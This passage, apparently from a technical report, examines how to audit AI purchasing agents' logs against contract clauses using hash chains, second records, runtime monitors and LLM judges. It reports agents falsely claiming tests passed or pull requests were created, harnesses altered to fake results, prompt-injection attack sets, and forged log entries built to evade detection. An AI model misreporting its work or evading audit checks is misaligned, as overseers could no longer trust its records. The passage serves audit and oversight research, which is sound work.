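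A public blockchain is a list of transactions that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules. Sharif suggests that an operator could store a session's hash on one, or with a timestamping authority. Either shows that the hash existed by a certain time. The blockchain's advantage is that no single firm can quietly alter it or take it offline by going bankrupt. That could matter if the record has to last ten years, or if the supplier suspects that the manufacturer influences the witness.

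But a blockchain does not compare one checkpoint with the next. The manufacturer could store hashes of two different logs and later reveal only the convenient one, just as it could with two timestamps. The witness still has to follow one identified series of checkpoints. Public blockchains can also record time too imprecisely for clause A. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and a block's stated time can be wrong by an hour or more. A private blockchain run by the manufacturer and its partners is a shared database, and its value as evidence depends on whether those partners are independent.

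For the supply contract, two unrelated witnesses would give most of the protection of a blockchain with less trouble. A firm that also wants to use a blockchain can occasionally record the hash of its latest checkpoint there, at little cost.

### Erasing personal data

A log that reveals every change causes a problem when the law requires a change. Suppose a manager leaves the manufacturer and, once no legal claim is possible, asks it to erase the manager's name from old approvals. Deleting the name changes the hash of each of those records, and a checking program cannot distinguish the deletion from a fraudulent edit.

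The cleanest solution is to keep personal data out of the protected log. In Mih's design, each entry is normally only a hash, and the record itself is in ordinary storage. The manufacturer can delete the record and keep the hash, and every proof still works. Deleting the record is not enough if its contents are easy to guess, such as an approval by one of a few former managers. The random number that protects neighbouring events in a Merkle tree also helps with this, if the manufacturer stores it with the record and deletes both. Another option is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key.

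Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and links and adds the reason for deletion. Because the next record no longer matches the tombstone, the tombstone also carries the original record's hash, and checking programs accept the mismatch. It keeps the old signature too, although nobody can check it once the signed text is gone. The draft also recommends keeping a fingerprint of the deleted content if the original record had one. Unless a random number was mixed in, that fingerprint may let someone recover a name, so Sharif's statement that tombstones remove all personal data is too strong.

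Emirdag redacts sensitive fields before the operator signs, so the custodian never receives them, and leaves any later erasure to the custodian. But the custodian must use storage that nobody can overwrite, so a manager's name that slips into a free-text summary is hard to remove. The risk is greater on a public blockchain. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, advised against storing personal data on one where that conflicts with data-protection principles.

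Every method of erasure also gives a dishonest operator a way to remove evidence. The manufacturer could delete the record of the 12,400-euro order and cite data protection. The remaining hash would show that a record had existed, but not what was in it. Someone outside the purchasing team should therefore have to approve any deletion, and that approval should be recorded in the authorisation system. The deletion should remove the personal details but leave the order number, amount and date. If the manufacturer deletes a whole approval record instead, the suggested contract term on missing records would apply.

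## Finding what the record leaves out

Even if every checkpoint matches and nobody has deleted anything, the March log may lack an order that the agent placed or contain an event that never happened. Hash chains and checkpoints help detect changes to entries after the harness writes them, but not errors in what it wrote or left out. To find those errors, an auditor needs to compare the log with a record of the same actions that the harness did not write.

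### How an unaltered log can be wrong

Gaps can appear without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the released software 28 times with GPT-5.5. The saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, with gaps in 19 of the runs, although each record looked complete. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came several at a time and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The other two had no explanation.

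The refused calls never ran, so no completed action was missing from the records. But a refused call can still matter for clause A, as with the blocked 18,000-euro order that came before two orders for 9,000 euros each.

A log can also accurately record a false statement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports on their own work with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed only reading and searching. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but its log contained no command that would create one. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore count the calls to the ordering system and that system's replies, because "order sent" in the agent's summary shows only that the model wrote those words.

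Dai and colleagues also tested deliberate falsehood. They had a harness called aider protect its record with a hash chain, then modified aider to misreport what happened during a run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, because each hash covers whatever the harness writes, true or false.

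### Why the agent's log cannot settle the claim alone

Zhao turns this weakness into a proof. It concerns "sound" rules, meaning rules that return "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that did not happen.
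- An independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

Now imagine two possible histories of March. In one, the agent places 38 large orders, all properly approved. In the other, it places the same 38 and one more without approval, and the harness does not log the extra order. The argument then takes four steps:

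1. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must give both the same verdict.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the unapproved order.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it.
4. A sound rule must therefore answer "undecidable".

The supplier's order book can help tell the two histories apart because it would list 38 orders in one and 39 in the other. Signing the log does not help, because the same 38 entries carry the same valid signatures in both histories. A checkpoint held by an outside witness does not help either if the witness sees only what the harness submits.

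Proving a breach takes much less evidence than supporting a claim of compliance, because one authenticated exception is enough. If a complete grant log contains no grant for the 12,400-euro order, every history consistent with the records contains a breach, whatever else the agent did in March. To support a claim of compliance, the auditor needs records that would have shown any unapproved order, including one that nobody suspected.

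The first assumption is generous, since harnesses can record things that never happened. Without it, the record still cannot support the claim, because there are only more possible histories to consider. The record also becomes weaker evidence against the claim, since an entry in the agent's log no longer proves that the agent placed the order. The auditor would also need the supplier's record or a delivery note. The second assumption is harder to meet, particularly when one firm runs both systems.

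Soundness is also a strict standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Auditors of human conduct need only reasonable assurance, and a judge may find a well-kept log persuasive without a second record. The proof shows that the log cannot rule out an unrecorded breach, but it does not show how likely one is.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

*Hearsay*, first posted in September 2026, is the most thorough test so far of whether a reader can spot a false record from the record itself. Dai and colleagues began by searching the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another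 vendor also found no framework that qualified. People checked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not these.

The researchers then ran five of the frameworks on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. Each framework attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes each time, making 140 runs. The researchers later added 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and, on three of the frameworks, 84 with GPT-5.5.

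To test readers, they copied 115 records from the first set and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, changed one or added one. They refined the changes until a model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. A model from another vendor did slightly better, at 60.9 per cent. Three models and a human panel then judged the copies one at a time:

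| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's high score came largely from suspicion, as it also rejected two in five of the unaltered records.

Given the record, the same models named the fault in the code in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the final code. They also had to quote the passages behind their answers and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words backed each passage. They overstated this backing, claiming it for a share of their quotations 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check found. A confident, correct explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that the record behind it is sound.

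Records that were false from the start gave similar results. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted all 14 records with an added sentence. But it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, too small a difference to rely on. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 11 of the 14 honest records, so its doubts were weak evidence that a record was false. Newer models may be better at spotting clumsy additions, but no reader can detect an omission if the remaining text is exactly what an honest run would have produced.

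### What an outside ledger found

Dai and colleagues then added a ledger, kept outside the harness, that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a changed entry. Some differences are harmless, such as a notice that the harness writes, so the rules for each record format included a short list of exemptions.

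The comparison found all 28 of the falsehoods that aider's hash chain had verified. The harder tests used one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three formats | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
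| GPT-5.5 runs, two formats added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is uncertain because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. The GPT-5.5 figures are more convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. In that test, the comparison also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged all of them.

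They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add 100 false entries that would escape detection. The original check caught 65, and the other 35 all exploited the same gap. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format. The original check had flagged none of those.

A ledger of model traffic cannot expose a false result if the harness alters the result before it reaches either the model or the ledger. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass in this way. The part of the ledger that monitored running programs exposed all 11 changes because it had separately logged that the test program ended in failure. Similarly, a ledger beside a purchasing agent's model would show which order the model requested, but only the supplier or the ordering system could show which order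 was sent.

The study covered short programming tasks run by one research team, so its detection rates may not hold for purchasing. The ledger needed few resources, though. Logging added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger took up just under three times as much storage as the records it checked.

### Matching the orders in both directions

For clause A, the supplier already keeps a suitable second record. Suppose the agent's log lists 38 orders above 10,000 euros in March and the supplier's order book lists 39. The difference in totals shows that something is wrong but not how much. All 38 might match, leaving one extra, or 37 might match, leaving one order only in the log and two only in the book. Even equal totals could hide one error on each side. The auditor has to match individual orders:

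1. Take each order in the supplier's book and look for it in the agent's log. This tests whether the log is complete.
2. Take each order in the agent's log and look for it in the supplier's book. This tests whether the logged orders happened.
3. Take each matched order and compare the amount, date and order number in the two records.
4. Look for a grant for every order, including those that appear in only one record.

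The match should use an order number that both systems hold. Matching by amount and date is risky, because the two 9,000-euro orders from the same afternoon would look alike. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much inexact matching can harm estimates when an auditor uses several incomplete logs to work out how many actions took place. When software matched records by what each action did, the estimate's range contained the true number 89 per cent of the time on office tasks and 40 per cent on infrastructure tasks. With exact identifiers, the range contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time on both.

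Suppose all 38 logged orders match, and the extra one in the supplier's book is for 13,100 euros on 18 March, sent from the agent's account. Several explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Where to check | What it means for clause A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent placed the order and the log lost it | The ordering system's records, or the model provider's copy of the agent's calls | The order needs a grant |
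| The agent ordered by email, so the log lists "send email" | The mail gateway and the full log | The order needs a grant |
| An employee used the agent's account | Sign-in records, and the employee | The order still needs approval, but falls outside the claim about the agent |
| The supplier booked a retry as a new order | The idempotency key and delivery notes | There was no extra order |
| The supplier recorded the wrong amount, or an order that did not exist | Delivery notes and payments | The order was smaller, or never happened |

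Some orders appear to be extra only because the two firms made their lists differently. An order for 9,900 euros before VAT comes to 11,781 euros with German VAT, so it would appear among the supplier's large orders if that list included tax. An order sent near midnight on 31 March may fall in different months in the two systems. The auditor should therefore ask for all the supplier's orders from late February to early April and apply the limit and dates afterwards.

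Zhao describes a similar case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and a signed log shows three. Because people also used the account, the fourth email stays undecidable until another record identifies its sender. The 13,100-euro order likewise can't be attributed to the agent until a record shows who placed it. If the agent placed it and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the order is a violation. If an employee placed it without approval, the manufacturer has still broken clause A, which covers every large order, but the order falls outside the claim, which covers only the agent's orders.

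The 12,400-euro order without a grant may already contradict the March claim, but the extra order could be a second violation. In a month where every logged order complied, an extra order could be the only sign of a breach.

An order that appears only in the agent's log needs an explanation too. The connection may have failed before the order reached the supplier, the supplier may have rejected it, or the harness may have logged an order that never existed. The auditor should check the ordering system's reply before counting the order.

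### Estimating what both records missed

Matching finds orders that at least one record contains. Biologists who cannot count every animal use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number they never saw, and Theodoro applies it to agents' actions. In its simplest form, with two records, the estimate is:

```
missing from both = (only in record 1 × only in record 2) / in both
```

Suppose that, over a year, 120 orders appear in both the agent's log and the warehouse's delivery list, 20 appear only in the log, and 12 appear only in the delivery list. The log contains 120 of the 132 orders on the delivery list, or ten in eleven. If it also contains ten in eleven of the orders missing from the delivery list, then the 20 it contains are part of a total of 22, and two orders are missing from both records. The formula gives the same result: 20 × 12 / 120 = 2.

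Theodoro tested a version of this method on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the components that delivered the logs. The estimate came with a range meant to contain the true number 95 per cent of the time, and the range did so in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults; counting them all as failures would give 269 of 300. The method needed a record of the system's final state, such as the orders that existed at the end. With only the two activity logs, which failed together, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

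The method is a poor fit for clause A. It assumes that the two records miss orders independently, but someone hiding an order would try to keep it out of both. In one simulation, the success rate fell to 19 per cent when actions not visible in the final state were lost slightly more often than others, and nothing in the result revealed the problem. The estimate also cannot identify the missing orders or show whether anyone approved them. A manufacturer could use it to see how unreliable its logging is, which may be a good reason to fix the logging.

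### Choosing a second writer

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of consequential action and comparing its record with the agent's log routinely. Frequent comparison helps because the other evidence needed to explain a difference may still exist. The best choice depends on the clause:

| Second writer | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Which orders arrived, and for how much (clause A) | Whether a manager approved them |
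| The authorisation system | Which orders and amounts managers approved (clause A) | Whether the agent placed the orders |
| The payment gateway or bank | When and how much the buyer paid (clause B) | When invoices arrived, and which invoices a combined payment covers |
| The mail gateway | Which emails left the firm, and to whom (clause C) | Prices sent through a search query or another website |

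No single party's records are enough to check clause A. The supplier's book shows that an order exists, and the grant log shows whether a manager approved it. An approval that only the harness recorded adds no independent evidence. The supplier has a strong reason to list every order because it wants to be paid. Under clause C, a rival that received the prices has no such reason to report them.

**Shared accounts.** If buyers and the agent use one login, even a perfect gateway log cannot show which of them acted. The manufacturer should give the agent its own account and prevent people from using it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which a separate program holds the agent's credentials and signs each call that needs them. The program records which agent acted, on whose authority and on what target, as well as any refusals. An administrator can stop the program,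 but it sends a regular signal, so a gap in the signal reveals the interruption.

A gateway's log is complete only if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway. An agent that can run its own programs might place ten orders from a script while the gateway logs a single call. Theodoro gave an agent a tool for running scripts and predicted that the agent would use it for 5 to 30 per cent of its actions. The agent used it for 86 per cent. Consecutive order numbers can expose lost entries, but an order that bypasses the numbering system leaves no gap. The manufacturer therefore has to block other routes. Dai and colleagues did this in their GPT-5.5 tests by cutting off all network access except through the logging system, and no outside connection succeeded.

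Two files can look independent even though the same software writes both. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, treats a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. This check can reveal a later deletion, but not a call that OpenClaw left out of both files when it ran. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a better separation, in which the agent can read the logs of intercepted commands but not change them. The operator still controls those logs, so they offer the supplier little protection if the operator is a dishonest manufacturer.

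A record kept outside the firm is stronger. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the researchers' ledger exactly. But for the two frameworks added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An operator that plans to rely on these copies should retrieve them promptly and check that none are missing.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The operator could not forge receipts without a service's key. Under clause C, a receipt from an outside search service could reveal a query that the harness never logged. A service could still collude with the operator, and the public log might return only some of the matching receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that services have little reason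 to take part, and in May 2026 none did.

**Privacy.** A second writer creates a second copy of sensitive information. A mail gateway that stores full messages will hold employees' correspondence as well as the agent's, and the supplier's order book contains other customers' purchases. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends selective logging and controlled access for this reason, and Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. For clause A, the supplier could provide only the order number, amount, time and sending account of each of the manufacturer's orders. Clause C is harder, because a list of recipients cannot show whether a message contained a price. Figuera's receipts protect the text by storing only hashes of what the agent sent, so the auditor would still need the original message to check for a price.

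## Checking the record against the rule

After the auditor matches the agent's log with the supplier's order book, the March list contains 39 large orders that each need a verdict. A monitor, which is a program that reads a trace and reports where the trace breaks a formally stated rule, can do most of this work.

### How a monitor reads a trace

From here on, the example differs in two ways. The 12,400-euro order now has a grant, but the grant was late, and the authorisation system's log is missing one hour instead of a whole day.

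Approvals and orders come from different systems, so the auditor first merges them into a single trace, sorted by time. The monitor reads this trace one event at a time. For clause A, it keeps a list of the approvals it has read so far and looks for a match whenever it reaches an order above 10,000 euros. This is how it would read part of 12 March:

| Time | Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
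| 09:10 | Manager approves order 4470 for 15,000 euros | Adds the approval to its list |
| 11:30 | Agent places order 4470 for 15,000 euros | Finds the approval and reports nothing |
| 13:00 | Agent places order 4471 for 8,200 euros | Skips it, because it is below the limit |
| 14:05 | Agent places order 4472 for 12,400 euros | Finds no approval and reports the order |
| 14:20 | Manager approves order 4472 for 12,400 euros | Adds the approval, which cannot cure the earlier order |

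The monitor never has to go back to earlier events, because the list holds everything about the past that clause A depends on.

To check clause B, the monitor keeps a list of unpaid invoices with their due dates. It removes an invoice when the buyer pays or disputes it, and reports a violation if the due date passes first. A missed payment produces no event, so the trace needs a regular time signal, such as an entry every midnight. Without one, the monitor will not detect the missed deadline until another event is recorded.

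### The verdict for March

The 39 orders fall into four groups:

| Orders | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A grant for the same order and amount, earlier than the order | Complies |
| 1 | Order at 14:05 on 12 March, grant at 14:20 | Violates, if the grant log is complete up to 14:05 |
| 1 | Order at 10:40 on 24 March, no surviving grant, grant log lost from 10:00 to 11:00 | Undecidable |
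| 1 | Order for 13,100 euros on 18 March, no grant, sender unknown | Undecidable |

For the order placed at 14:05, the monitor shows only that the file contains no earlier approval. The manager might have approved the order at 14:00 and the system might have lost that grant, in which case the one from 14:20 is a duplicate. To call the order a violation, the auditor needs evidence that the grant log is complete from the creation of the order number until 14:05. Gaps before that period do not matter, because a grant has to name the order. Neither do gaps after it, because the rule requires approval before the order is placed. If the authorisation system numbers its grants consecutively, an unbroken series over the period would be good evidence that the log is complete.

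The order of 24 March is different because a manager could have approved it in the first forty minutes of the lost hour. A backup of the grant log or a valid grant number on the supplier's copy of the order might settle whether one did.

The auditor cannot tell whether the 13,100-euro order broke the rule because nobody has established who sent it, the agent or an employee. If permission had been granted beforehand, the order would have been acceptable either way, and the auditor could have stopped looking for the sender.

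The late approval therefore contradicts the March claim. The two undecidable orders cannot change that, but the auditor should still report them because the number of violations could be one, two or three.

### Deciding what the log can decide

Hospitals face the same difficulty, because their logs rarely contain everything that privacy law asks about. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, describe an algorithm that checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter rule. It treats each basic statement, such as "the manager approved order 4472", as true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown for four reasons, all of which occur in the supply contract:

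- It calls for a judgement, as clause D does.
- It concerns the future, like the payment of an invoice that is not yet due.
- Another system holds the answer, as the authorisation system does for grants.
- Nobody recorded what happened, as in the lost hour.

One example is a rule that a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. After the algorithm's first pass, the hospital's duty to answer her by day 33 remains to be checked. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The second pass confirms Bob's role, the recipient and the date. A person must still decide whether the message contained her medical record, and whether it was infeasible to answer on day 3 and on day 7, the other recorded time before Bob's reply.

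Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, and that the shorter rule contains only statements the log left unknown and gives the same answer as the original on any fuller log. They applied the algorithm to the 84 disclosure clauses of HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. They estimate that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the basic statements in another 24. A later version, described in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), was fast enough for practical use when tested on simulated hospital logs.

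The algorithm would return "false" for the whole March claim because of the late approval. The auditor should therefore apply it to each order separately, which keeps the two questions about 18 and 24 March open. The auditor also has to specify which parts of the grant log are complete. Otherwise the algorithm cannot determine whether a missing approval is false or unknown.

Two logs may also contradict each other, for example if one records a grant as 12,400 euros and the other as 14,200. A three-valued monitor can treat the amount as unknown until somebody finds out which log is right.

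### When the monitor misreads an event

Clause A depends on numbers and names that software can copy from fixed fields. Other rules depend on what a piece of text contains, so another program has to classify the text before the monitor can apply the rule. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, measured how much harm mistakes in that step do. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks four rules from the GDPR:

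- Where a purpose requires consent, the person consented to it before the agent used their data.
- Every purpose is one that the firm declared.
- A tool call carries only the kinds of data that its purpose needs.
- After a person asks for erasure, no later event discloses that person's identity.

All four rules depend on the firm's policy or on earlier events. If a customer writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," C-Trace ignores the statement because only the firm's own consent system can record consent. A filter that examines one message at a time cannot check whether consent was recorded. Microsoft's Presidio, a filter of that type, missed nearly all the consent violations in the tests.

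Kahani and colleagues wrote the same rules in three forms: Python code that runs beside the agent, code in the policy language Rego that an outside auditor can apply to a stored trace, and temporal-logic formulas for MonPoly, an established monitor. The Python and MonPoly versions agreed on all 400 traces compared, and the Python and Rego versions on all 720. An auditor can therefore repeat the check without relying on the operator's software. But the agreement does not show that the rules interpret the GDPR correctly, and all three versions would make the same mistake if an event were mislabeled.

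Kahani and colleagues tested the C-Trace monitor on four agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and banking, with instructions that kept the underlying model from refusing improper requests. When every label was right, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms on harmless conversations. They then removed some of the data categories that the monitor would have seen and, in a separate test, added wrong ones. The table gives the worst result among the four agents.

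| Error rate | Consent violations missed | Purpose violations missed | Excess data missed | Disclosures after erasure missed | False alarms from added categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

The missing categories did not affect the purpose rule because it does not use them. For the supply contract, this kind of error is mainly a danger under clause C, where software has to recognise a supplier's price in an email and decide whether the recipient is a third party. Before relying on the monitor, the manufacturer should measure that software's error rate on the company's own emails.

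### What missing approvals do to accuracy

A monitor also performs badly when the trace lacks the events that its rules refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on agent runs that other researchers had recorded. One collection, AgentDojo, contains banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. In some runs, the documents the agent read contained planted instructions meant to make it act against its user. Another collection, STAC, has 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action. The monitor applied five general rules, such as requiring earlier approval for every payment, deletion or outgoing message.

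| Runs | Share the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack sequences | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |
| Successful attacks in banking tasks only | 97.4% |
| Harmless runs in banking tasks only | 79.2% |

Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC sequences as MonPoly, so the fault lay in the records rather than in MonPoly. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and only six of the STAC sequences do. When a trace contains no approvals, a monitor that requires one for every payment flags every payment, including the legitimate ones that make up much of banking. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword search would have produced the same verdicts. Neither collection has real timestamps, so rules with time limits could not be tested on them.

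In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start of each run and never gets another turn, so there is no chance to approve anything and better logging would not have added approvals to the record. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before they change a booking or an order, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs contain the user's explicit permission before the change. The manufacturer could have the same problem as AgentDojo if it adds an approval field to its log but its agent never stops to ask a manager.

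More specific rules reduced false alarms. The payment rule alone flagged 44 per cent of harmless banking runs. A narrower version, which flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared earlier in the account data, flagged 24 per cent, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. Such a rule is only as reliable as the history it depends on, and outsiders can sometimes influence what appears in a trace.

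Other studies had better results with rules written for the task. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, the five general rules caught 23.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo wrote rules from R-Judge's list of risks in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). Their rules caught 87 per cent, and 97 per cent of the alarms were correct. *VIGIL*, which derives its rules from the documentation of the tools an agent uses, caught 95.8 per cent of violations in 152 labelled runs, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. A contract with precise clauses should be closer to the rules in these two studies than to the five general ones.

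To make future traces more useful, Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event carry twelve fields:

| Fields | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | When the order went out, and in which run |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The agent used "place order" to make a purchase |
| `object`, `recipient` | The order number and the supplier |
| `approval_id` | The number of the grant |
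| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from, and whether the monitor may rely on it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The status of the order before and after the call |

The manufacturer could start with the twelve fields, but it would have to add the amount, the policy version and the model version, which the proposal omits.

### Comparing the trace with a whole procedure

A monitor tests particular rules, but sometimes the parties have agreed on a whole procedure, such as a dozen steps in a set order, and want to know where the agent departed from it. Conformance checking, developed for this purpose in process mining (the study of business procedures through their event logs), compares each trace with a model of the intended procedure.

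*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main techniques. The first checks the trace against a set of rules, much as a monitor does. The second, token replay, moves markers through a diagram of the procedure as it reads the trace and counts the markers that are missing or left over. The third, alignment, finds the smallest set of insertions and deletions that would make the trace fit the model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignment the state of the art.

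Take a purchasing procedure with six steps, and the trace of the 12,400-euro order:

```
procedure:  draft, approve, order, deliver, invoice, pay
trace:      draft, order, approve, deliver, invoice, pay
```

The trace fits after two edits, which insert "approve" before the order and delete the "approve" after it. Moving "order" instead would also take two edits, so the edits do not show whether the approval was late or the order was early. A common score compares the number of edits with the twelve needed to delete the whole trace and insert the whole procedure. Here the score is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83, which looks fairly good even though the order broke clause A. Such scores are useful for comparing months or models, but they cannot replace a verdict on a clause that a single exception breaches.

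Conformance checking suits the manufacturer better if it wants to see where thousands of purchases commonly depart from the expected process, including in ways that nobody thought to forbid. It works less well for an agent that may reach the same result by many routes, because a strict model will flag harmless detours. The events also need consistent names, and *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) points out that ordinary agent traces lack them. A call to "send email" might be an order, a complaint or a request for a quotation, so somebody has to label it before a process-mining tool can use it. The paper's proposed method uses XES, an existing standard for event logs, so that firms can use the tools they already have.

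Missing events need as much care here as they do in a monitor. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. If the procedure requires approval, the order from the lost hour could be conditionally compliant at best.

### Rules that need more than one run

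Clause C can be read as strictly as the information barrier between a deal room and a trading desk, so that the agent's messages to outsiders must be the same whatever prices the supplier charges. Computer scientists call such a rule a hyperproperty. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their logic, which evaluates one trace at a time, cannot express it.

To check whether an agent kept a supplier's prices from other firms, the auditor can rerun it with two price lists that differ only in those prices and compare the messages it sends to the other firms. The auditor needs many reruns with each list to tell a real difference from chance variation. A clear difference shows that the prices influenced the messages. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they did not. If the agent revealed a price in one run out of twenty, fifty reruns would miss it about 8 per cent of the time.

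A secret can also influence an agent's messages without being disclosed. An agent that knows it can buy at 4.20 euros may reject a competitor's offer of 4.50 without mentioning the lower price. The refusal depends on the secret, but clause C forbids disclosing prices, and ordinary readers would probably not call a refusal a disclosure. The auditor can use the comparison to find messages worth reading, and a person should decide which of them broke the clause.

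### Language models as judges of open terms

No monitor can compute whether the buyer used "reasonable endeavours" under clause D, but a language model can read the forecasts, the production plans and the later orders, and give an opinion with reasons. Some of the evidence on using language models as judges is encouraging, but it comes from tests on other kinds of question.

*EADC* (2026) compared a model's scores for the legal compliance of 36 responses with a legal expert's. The model's scores followed the expert's closely and were on average only 0.0264 higher, but the sample was small, and *EADC* still recommends human review of ambiguous cases. *PASTA* (2026), a system that checks descriptions of AI models against several policies, was tested against three experts. One of the measures counted a score as accurate if it fell within one point of the experts' score, but for clause D one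 point could be the difference between a breach and compliance.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely excerpts of documentation were to comply with articles of the AI Act. Their agreement was moderate, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions. A model that matches one lawyer's ratings perfectly may therefore not match another's.

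How often a model identifies violations correctly also depends on the type of question. Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR and asked it to identify violations that a separate program had already found. The model agreed with the program in 88 per cent of cases overall, and in 99 or 100 per cent for excess data and erasure, but in only 71 per cent for consent. They attribute the lower figure to real uncertainty about when a new use of a support channel requires consent, which is the kind of doubt a judge is usually asked to resolve.

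A high rate of agreement can also mislead when most answers are the same. Elkoussy and Perez compared their check for unsupported answers with a model judge, and the two agreed on 77.6 per cent of traces. The check rated 20.9 per cent of answers as supported and the judge 6.4 per cent. Random ratings in those proportions would agree about 75 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

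Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests, some of which date from 2024. But none of the studies tested a duty of reasonable endeavours, so the manufacturer would have to run its own test of a model as judge. Lawyers could first rate some old forecasts, including enough poor ones that a model couldn't match their ratings just by approving everything. The model would then rate the same forecasts against criteria that the parties had agreed, such as whether the buyer used the current production plan and promptly reported changes to it. If it did well, it could sort new forecasts and quote the passages it relied on. A person should still decide whether clause D was met, particularly if the judge and the agent use the same model, since they may make the same mistakes.

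### Blocking an action or checking it afterwards

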